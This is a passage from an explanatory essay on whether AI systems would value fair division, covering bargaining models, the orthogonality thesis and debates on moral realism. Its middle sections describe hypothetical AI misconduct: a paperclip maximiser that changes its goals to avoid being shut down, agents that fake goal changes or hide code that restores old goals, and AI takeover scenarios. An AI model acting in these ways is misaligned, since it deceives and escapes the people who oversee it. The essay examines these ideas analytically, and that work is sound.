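The habit would also have to apply to divisions in general, not just to familiar phrases about splitting money. If the weather system had a goal of dividing things fairly, it would apply the same standard to taking nine of ten hours of computing time as to keeping nine of ten dollars.

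The habit of offering half would then have to persist through training for results. Suppose a company rewards a negotiating system for the share it obtains, and its partners accept anything above 40 per cent. A system that offers half gives up almost a tenth of the sum unnecessarily in every deal, so training will tend to weaken the habit. The same training will preserve the habit if partners who get less than half take their business elsewhere.

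Even then, the training would equally reward a system that values fair division and one that has only learned what its partners will accept. The two would behave differently only where unfairness has no consequences. If training never includes such cases, it gives no reason to expect one kind of system over the other.

Agents plan for their goals, so one that valued fair division might point out an option its partner had overlooked, or pass up a chance to weaken the partner's position before the bargaining began. The standard ultimatum game can't reveal such planning, because the proposer's only decision is how much to offer.

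### Changing one's own goals

An agent that could edit its own goals might give itself a fairness preference for selfish reasons, although an agent should usually resist any change to its goals. A system that wants only paperclips, the stock example of a pointless goal in discussions of AI risk, would judge a new goal by how many paperclips it would lead to, and wanting something else will usually lead to fewer.

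Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that bargaining can give an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, a reason to change its goals. It would have this reason if it expected to do better by its old goals after the change, it cared how others treated it, and others could at least partly observe its goals.

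They illustrate this with a story about a paperclip maximiser whose programmers are likely to turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would know it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. It expects more paperclips this way than if they turned it off. When it later becomes powerful enough to do as it likes, it no longer wants to harm them.

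The same reasoning applies when two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one visibly changes its goals so that it would hate to receive less than $80, the other will probably let it have $80. This is Frank's idea of a preference as a commitment, except that the agent chooses the preference for itself. The new preference would still be intrinsic, whatever the agent's reason for adopting it.

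But this agent has made itself greedy, and would get nothing from another agent with the same preference. As in Ellingsen's model, insisting on half is better only if enough others do the same, and an agent surrounded by flexible partners gains more by insisting on $80. Miller and colleagues themselves say we should be very uncertain about how an AGI would change its goals to bargain better.

Their discussion of blackmail gives a better reason to expect some standard of fairness. An agent that hated giving in to blackmail would be a poor target for it. A partner who insists on at least $80 looks rather like a blackmailer, but one who asks for $50 does not, and neither does a café that won't serve a coffee until the customer pays. To tell these cases apart, the agent needs some idea of which demands are reasonable. But an agent that wants only paperclips could use that idea purely as a tool.

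An agent that can show others its code could publish a rule for refusing unfair offers and bind itself to that rule, so it may not need to change its goals.

Others would also have reason to doubt the change. An agent gains more by pretending to change its goals than by changing them, and it could hide a program that later restored the old ones. An agent that has edited itself once might also do so again. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that agrees with an ally to value thumbtacks as much as paperclips. The two then meet a powerful third system that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. The extra thumbtacks make this worthwhile under their new goals, so the former paperclip maximiser ends up hating paperclips. It could have protected itself by accepting only later changes that its original goals would also approve of, but an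 ally may not trust an agent that still uses its old goals to decide which changes to accept.

However, if everyone knows that agents can make such changes, an agent that declines to make one looks suspicious. Miller and colleagues make this point about honesty, and it could also apply to fairness. If agents could easily prove that they valued fair division, partners might assume that any agent without such proof was planning to take more.

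The argument challenges only a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Miller and colleagues distinguish the strong version, that this holds in every environment, from a weak version, that every such combination is possible in at least one environment. A more intelligent agent understands bargaining better and so may change its goals in ways that a less intelligent one wouldn't. Where many equally advanced systems struggle to survive, Miller and colleagues expect each to give up nearly everything it originally wanted in order to influence the others.

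That doesn't refute Bostrom's main point that intelligence alone won't make a system see paperclips as pointless, but it weakens the inference that a system will keep its original goals. But the goals that systems would converge on are those that best influence other systems, which might include fairness but could equally include a desire for revenge.

### Which of evolution's conditions hold for AI systems

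Selection is more likely to favour a fairness preference if others can detect it, if partners deal with each other repeatedly and have similar power, and if learning a separate rule for each case is impractical. These conditions come from models of evolving populations, but similar pressures would act on AI systems if developers kept copying and retraining the ones that did best in negotiations.

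| Condition | Many AI systems of similar power | One dominant system |
|---|---|---|
| Others can see the preference | Possibly, if inspection becomes reliable | Perhaps, but they can do little about it |
| Partners deal repeatedly | Often | Yes, but they can't punish unfairness |
| Partners have similar power | Yes | No |
| Separate rules cost too much | Unclear | Unclear |

AI systems could be much easier to inspect than people. Miller and colleagues suggest that a group of them could submit their code to a program that reveals their goals and nothing else. This would be hard to do with today's neural networks, whose goals nobody wrote down. For example, the internal direction that Fan and colleagues labelled "altruism" may have represented only a tendency to accept offers. A system that passes an inspection could also be edited later to have different goals.

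Repeated dealings encourage fair behaviour more strongly when an agent is copied. If thousands of copies of one system bargain with different people, what one copy does is good evidence of what the others will do, so an unfair offer could damage the reputation of them all. Copies will also often bargain with each other, which is an extreme form of the assortment (like meeting like) that Skyrms assumed. A system that demands 80 per cent from everyone would get nothing from its own copies, because their combined demands would exceed the total.

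However, copies can probably recognise each other, and then, as with the secret handshake, they can divide equally among themselves and demand more from everyone else. In O'Connor's models, two groups who can tell each other apart may settle on unequal shares that last indefinitely. People and AI systems would usually be easy to tell apart, so fair dealing among AI systems would be weak evidence that they would deal fairly with people.

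It is unclear whether an artificial agent would do better with a general preference for fairness than with separate rules. A system with a large memory could store a rule for every kind of bargain, and one that reasons quickly could work out the most profitable demand each time, so neither would gain much from a general preference. But developers can't train a system on every kind of bargain it will meet, and a single preference might carry over to new cases more reliably than a long list of rules.

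A single dominant system does not meet the most important condition, because nobody it deals with can usefully refuse. Miller and colleagues accept that the full orthogonality thesis holds in this case. But they add that such a system might expect to meet others of similar power elsewhere in the universe, and might treat life on Earth well as a signal to them.

A system could also have acquired a preference for fairness before it became dominant. The paperclip maximiser in the story changed its goals while it was weak and kept the new ones when it no longer had to. A fairness preference could last in the same way if the system had come to value fairness for its own sake before it became dominant. If it had learned fairness only as a bargaining policy, it would stop being fair when its partners lost the power to refuse.

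### Kindness towards those who cannot bargain

If a dominant system has no reason to bargain, people might still hope that it would be kind, giving some weight to what others want even if they are powerless. Fairness in bargaining instead concerns how agents divide gains that they usually need each other to obtain. A kind system might divide its resources very unequally and leave people only a tiny part, while a system that cared only about fair bargains might leave nothing to people who had nothing to offer it.

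AI safety researchers Nate Soares and Paul Christiano have debated whether AI systems would have even a trace of kindness. Soares thinks that humans happened to inherit concern for others, and that AI systems won't acquire it by default in a form we would welcome. Christiano agrees that such concern isn't guaranteed, but doubts that it would be entirely absent. He thinks people would collectively devote much more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want, and asks why anyone should be confident that an AI system would devote less than a trillionth.

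He mainly argues that humans are the only example we have of highly intelligent minds, and they have some kindness. The more varied and untidy a mind's preferences are, the more likely at least a few of them are kind. Selection barely acts against a preference that is such a small disadvantage. AI systems also learn by imitating people, and training rewards them for being kind to people, or at least for seeming kind.

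Soares replies that there are many ways to care about the preferences of weak agents, and most of them would not be good for us. A system might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful people survived. He also doubts that humans are kind in the required sense. He thinks that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would rather teach it the meaning of friendship than give it what it wanted. Christiano answers that most people who want to help someone will try something else if they see that she hates the proposed help. He seems right on this point, since an agent can avoid an outcome that people regard as no better than death without having a perfect theory of what they want.

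Soares said the discussion had moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI that took over might keep people alive and change them to suit itself. Christiano accepted that if developers keep training a system on cases where kindness is a serious disadvantage, it will eventually stop being kind. He also thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people.

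Even if Christiano is right, his argument gives little reason to expect fair bargaining. A trace of kindness can matter because a millionth of a very large amount may be enough for people to live on, but a trace of inequity aversion changes almost nothing. Under the Fehr–Schmidt function, an agent with α and β of one millionth refuses only offers below about a millionth of the sum, and as a dictator it keeps everything. A fairness preference strong enough to matter would make a dominant system give up a lot, so training or selection for results would act much more strongly against it than against a trace preference.

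The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a kind of concern that lies between kindness and fair division. He thinks a nice agent gives the preferences of others some weight for their own sake. On this view, the fact that aliens don't want to die is a reason not to kill them, even if they want quite different things from us. His argument is about what human ethics involves, including how people should treat AI systems with different values, and he doesn't claim that AI systems will be nice in this way.

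Carlsmith imagines a group of people who mainly want to make paperclips. They are honest and obey the law, and because they are unusually productive, they gradually come to control most of the world's resources. Everyone else stays safe and has plenty of space for their own projects, but most of the future goes to paperclips. Carlsmith considers this a terrible waste, but very different from killing their neighbours and taking their property. The paperclip makers respect other people without dividing anything equally, so respect for others would not guarantee people an equal share.

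Carlsmith also notes that tolerance and respect for boundaries have practical benefits, which often depend on the two sides having roughly comparable power. He thinks such a balance may exist between people and AI systems during crucial stages of AI development, and he is interested in arrangements that would give AI systems a reason to work with people on a broadly fair project. During those stages people could still refuse a bad deal, so AI systems would have a reason to learn fair bargaining, whatever their goals. They would continue to bargain fairly after people lost that power only if they had come to value fairness for its own sake.

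## Does an evolved or shared sense of fairness tell us what is fair?

It wouldn't follow that people ought to split things evenly even if biologists showed exactly how selection gave people a preference for even splits, and even if aliens and AI systems also asked for half when they bargained as equals. An account of selection explains where the preference came from, and the claim that many kinds of agent would come to share it is a prediction. The claim that fairness is right is about what people have reason to do, so it needs its own argument.

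The models that explain equal shares also explain unequal ones. Two visibly different groups can settle on a convention that always gives one of them more. If explaining a convention justified it, this unequal convention would be justified too. O'Connor borrows the philosopher Charles Mills's distinction between the social contracts that societies actually developed and the conditions that would justify a contract. The models she reviews concern only actual contracts.

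### What the models explain

Even the historical claim is easy to overstate. In Skyrms's model of cake division, players who demand too much get less cake on average, so fewer players copy them, but the model includes no blame or guilt. D'Arms and colleagues doubt that a tendency to demand half has much to do with a concept of justice. They cite the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who argued that evolutionary explanations of justice should try to explain moral feelings about justice, not particular principles.

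In *When evolutionary game theory explains morality, what does it explain?*, D'Arms (2000) complains that people who explain morality this way say very little about what morality is. On one plausible view, calling an act wrong implies that it deserves something like blame or punishment. An explanation of morality in this sense has to explain why people think greed deserves such a sanction, and D'Arms finds that Skyrms's model does not.

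Models of the ultimatum game come closer, because a refusal punishes the proposer. But a responder might refuse only to protect her reputation, without thinking that the proposer did anything wrong. Volkov argues in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model* that modellers can answer the critics if they specify what they mean by morality. He adopts the view that moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions, and offers a computer model as a proof of concept. Modellers can represent anger, for instance, as a link between being cheated and wanting to punish the cheat. A successful model of this kind would explain why cheated people get angry, but it would not show whether their anger is justified.

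### The debunking argument

Some philosophers think that an evolutionary explanation of a moral belief can undermine it. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) makes such an argument against realism, the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our attitudes. A realist about fairness might say that strangers should split a windfall evenly even if nobody believed this or would come to believe it after reflection.

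Street asks how selection is related to these truths. If there is no relation, our value judgements could be true only by luck, just as sailors who let the wind and tides steer could reach Bermuda only by luck. A realist may answer that reasoning has since corrected our judgements. Street replies that people can test a value judgement only against other value judgements, which selection also influenced.

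The realist can say instead that selection favoured ancestors who recognised truths about value, much as it favoured those who noticed predators. Street considers this a poor scientific explanation. Noticing a predator helps because the predator might eat you, but it is unclear how recognising an independent moral truth would help anyone survive. A simpler explanation is that value judgements helped by changing behaviour. Parents who thought they should care for their children left more descendants because they did care for them. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* explains that such a belief would seem to help the believer whether or not it is true. Street says her explanation also covers tendencies many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group.

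Her main examples concern survival, family and returning favours, but the argument extends to equal division. In Skyrms's game, demanding half succeeds because both players get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole cake. Suppose instead that when demands clash, the greedier player takes two thirds and leaves the other a third. If both demand two thirds, they fight, waste a fifth of the cake and get two fifths each. Demanding two thirds now earns more than demanding a half or a third, whatever the other player demands. Selection would therefore produce players who demand two thirds, and might also convince them that they deserve it.

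The players' positions are still interchangeable, so an even split is as fair as it was before. Changing only the result of a clash changed what selection favoured.

Street says her argument depends on her evolutionary claims being roughly right, and she supports them partly by pointing to similar tendencies in other animals, especially chimpanzees. For fairness this support is weak, because the large reanalysis by Ritov and colleagues found no evidence that animals object to inequality itself. Children's refusal of larger shares also appears in some societies and not others, so culture may account for much of our sense of fairness. But a cultural origin would not answer her challenge to realism, because people who copy whoever is doing well can pick up an advantageous habit whether or not it is fair, just as selection on genes can spread one.

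Street rejects realism about value rather than concluding that nothing is fair or valuable, because she finds it far-fetched that most of our value judgements are wrong. Someone who accepts her argument can still split things evenly and call this fair, in a sense that depends on human attitudes.

### Convergence as evidence

Realists have tried to defend the idea that natural selection tracked moral truth. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) argues that the three main objections to this idea are flawed. A realist could also point out that neighbours who copy each other, people who can change partners and simple learning programs can all arrive at equal shares. The realist could treat this convergence as evidence that equal shares are fair, just as the same story from several witnesses who have never met is usually some evidence that the story is true.

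The witnesses' agreement is evidence only if they would have been less likely to agree on a false story. In terms of probability,

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of agreement if the claim is true / chance of agreement if it is false)

Suppose agents in interchangeable positions would settle on equal shares 90 per cent of the time if equal division were objectively fair, and the need to coordinate would lead them to do so just as often if there were no moral fact. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, so seeing the agents settle on equal shares doesn't change the odds that equal division is objectively fair.

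The need to coordinate would probably produce equal division, because half is arithmetically the largest share that two agents can both demand and both receive. Under partner choice, each agent instead holds out for what it could get elsewhere, which is also a matter of payoffs. The supposedly independent routes to equality all depend on the agents having similar positions and needing each other's consent.

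The processes that lead agents in equal positions to split equally also lead to unequal shares when positions are unequal. If convergence on an equal split were evidence that equals deserve equal shares, then convergence on a small share for the weak would be evidence that the weak deserve less. A realist could dismiss the second result as a product of power, but to do so they must already have a view about which influences are fair.

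A more promising reply is to identify fairness with a natural fact. For example, a fair division might be one that interchangeable agents can all demand without waste. Selection could have made people sensitive to that. But suppose one community uses "fair" for equal shares and another uses it for shares in proportion to strength. Both usages describe something real and might help the people who have them. Street argues that if our attitudes determine which usage is correct, the view is no longer realist in her sense. If they don't, the realist has to explain why selection would have led us to the correct one, which is the original problem again.

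*Reason monolithism* (2023) describes a recent form of realism, whose most prominent defender is the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, that doesn't depend on natural selection having tracked moral truth. This view therefore avoids Street's dilemma as she stated it, though the paper argues that it faces another version.

### Fairness as what everyone could accept

Constructivists reject the idea of a moral truth independent of all attitudes. In one version Street describes, a person has a reason to do something if she would judge that she has one after making all her value judgements coherent. Contractarians about fairness apply a similar idea to groups, holding that a division is fair if everyone affected would accept it under suitable conditions. Agreement is then part of what makes a division fair, so nobody has to show that evolution led us to a fact about fairness beyond that agreement.

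This doesn't remove every difficulty that evolution creates. *Medusa's Gaze Reflected* (Graber, 2012) turns Street's argument around to pose a Darwinian dilemma for anti-realists. One apparent problem is that reflection has to start from the attitudes people already have. A community brought up to respect rank might reflect carefully and still give nobles the larger share.

Requiring everyone's agreement also rules out some equal divisions. Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, report that every leading legal notion of fairness they examined could conflict with the Pareto principle, which favours any change that makes everyone better off. Strict equality would mean giving two people 3 units each rather than 8 and 4, although both would be better off with the unequal division. If they cared only about their own shares, neither would agree to 3 each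 when the only alternative was 8 and 4.

The philosopher David Gauthier developed a contractarian theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), meant to show that people pursuing their own interests would have reason to accept moral limits. In his theory of bargaining, each person starts by claiming the most she could gain from cooperation. Her concession is the fraction of that gain she gives up, and the parties choose the outcome that makes the largest concession as small as possible. With two people, this gives the same result as Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution.

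The result of Gauthier's bargain depends heavily on what each person would have without a deal. He therefore adds a condition from John Locke: nobody may improve their position through dealings that make someone else worse off.

| Without a deal | Division of the 10 units (A–B) | Does Gauthier's condition allow this starting point? |
|---|---|---|
| Each produces 2 alone | 5–5 | Yes |
| A raids B, leaving A with 3 and B with 0 | 6.5–3.5 | No |
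| A is skilled and produces 6 alone, B produces 0 | 8–2 | Yes |

The condition excludes the gain from raiding, because A gets it by making B worse off, but allows the gain from skill, because A would have had the 6 units if B had never existed. Gauthier can therefore exclude agreements that reflect coercion, but not those that reflect talent, health or luck. Some people will find the 8–2 division fair, and others will think B is being penalised for something she can't help.

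It is also unclear why a powerful A would accept the condition. Gauthier answers that B has no reason to comply willingly with a deal she made only because of a threat. That gives A a reason for restraint if he needs B's willing cooperation and can't keep threatening her. If he can keep threatening her, she has a reason to comply, and self-interest gives A no reason to give up the extra 1.5 units. A contractarian can still call the raid unfair, but only by a standard that does not come from the bargain. People who have nothing to offer, such as the severely disabled, have no claim under the bargain.

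### Three people and a pie

A contractarian also has to decide what to do about someone who won't agree. In Yudkowsky's (2008) dialogue *The Bedrock of Fairness*, Xannon, Yancy and Zaire find a blueberry pie in a forest. Yancy proposes that they each take a third. Zaire says that because he is hungry, the fair division is half for him and a quarter for each of the others.

Xannon agrees with Yancy that each person should get a third of the pie, but also wants to settle the dispute fairly, by averaging everyone's opinion. Two people want Zaire to have a third and one wants him to have half, so he would get 14/36, or about 39 per cent. Zaire objects that there are only two theories of fairness, and asks why Yancy's should count double. Giving each theory equal weight would raise his share to about 42 per cent. Yancy replies that an equal split already takes Zaire's wishes into account, and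 that averaging rewards him for being selfish.

Averaging also encourages exaggeration. If Zaire claimed the whole pie and the others answered honestly, he would get five ninths. One commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue notes that the other two could protect themselves by making the same claims as Zaire. If each person asks for half and leaves a quarter for each of the others, the average is a third each. The shares are equal only because the procedure gave each person's opinion the same weight.

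Other commenters suggest different procedures. In one, someone sweeps a knife slowly round the pie, and anyone can call "cut" and take the slice. If each person wants as much pie as possible, anyone who waits for more than a third risks someone else calling first. Zaire would reject this procedure, because he denies that three people who are not equally hungry should have the same chance to call. Another procedure divides the pie in proportion to what each person claims.

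| Procedure | Zaire's share | What he or the others could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Moving knife | 33% | Whether everyone has an equal claim |
| Average, by person | 39% | Whether each person's opinion counts equally |
| Average, by theory | 42% | Whether each theory counts equally |
| In proportion to claims | 43% | Whether to take claims at face value |

Perhaps they could have agreed on a rule before anyone knew who would be hungry. A commenter proposes this for a group that may have been poisoned and has too little antidote for everyone. Applied to the pie, the idea can favour Zaire. Suppose a little more pie is worth 1/x to someone who already has a share x, but twice as much to whoever is hungry. The total benefit is greatest when the last crumb is worth the same to everyone. If z is the hungry person's share and x is each of the others', then

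2/z = 1/x, so z = 2x

The hungry person gets half and the others get a quarter each, as Zaire demanded. But Yancy could reject the calculation's assumptions that everyone's benefit counts equally and that the three can compare how much the pie matters to each of them.

Yancy would stop looking for a procedure, because for any rule, including a rule for choosing between rules, some possible mind will reject it, and so the search for universal agreement never ends. Yancy thinks fairness is symmetry, whether or not anyone accepts it. If all three had grown up believing that men should get twice as much pie as women, they might divide it that way without argument, but the division would still be unfair.

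This seems right about agreement but doesn't settle what symmetry requires. Zaire could state his claim as a rule that whoever is hungriest gets half, which would give Yancy half on a day when Yancy was hungriest. This rule treats the three people alike and responds to a difference in their needs. As one commenter points out, nobody thinks it fair to give everyone the same amount of insulin, whether or not they have diabetes. Symmetry rules out giving Zaire half because he is Zaire, or letting him apply the hunger rule only to himself, but it doesn't determine whether hunger should count.

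Zaire thinks the dispute over the pie is only about what each person wants. He wants half, and Yancy wants him to have a third. Xannon replies that moral arguments can persuade people with no stake in a dispute. Someone who came across a murderer and his victim, for example, would side with the victim. A bystander could likewise help settle the argument over the pie if all three cared what the bystander thought. But a bystander from a community that ranks people by fitness might side with whoever ranked highest, so the result of Xannon's test depends on who the bystander is.

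No procedure in the dialogue or the comments can settle the dispute for someone who rejects every standard behind it. People who share part of a standard can still make progress by checking whether Zaire is really hungry, asking him to apply his rule to others, and rejecting sets of claims that add up to more than one pie. Yudkowsky says in the comments that he was answering people who ask who gets to decide what counts as a "friendly" AI. Designers who instructed such an AI to average everyone's opinion would still have to decide whose opinions to count and how much weight to give each one.
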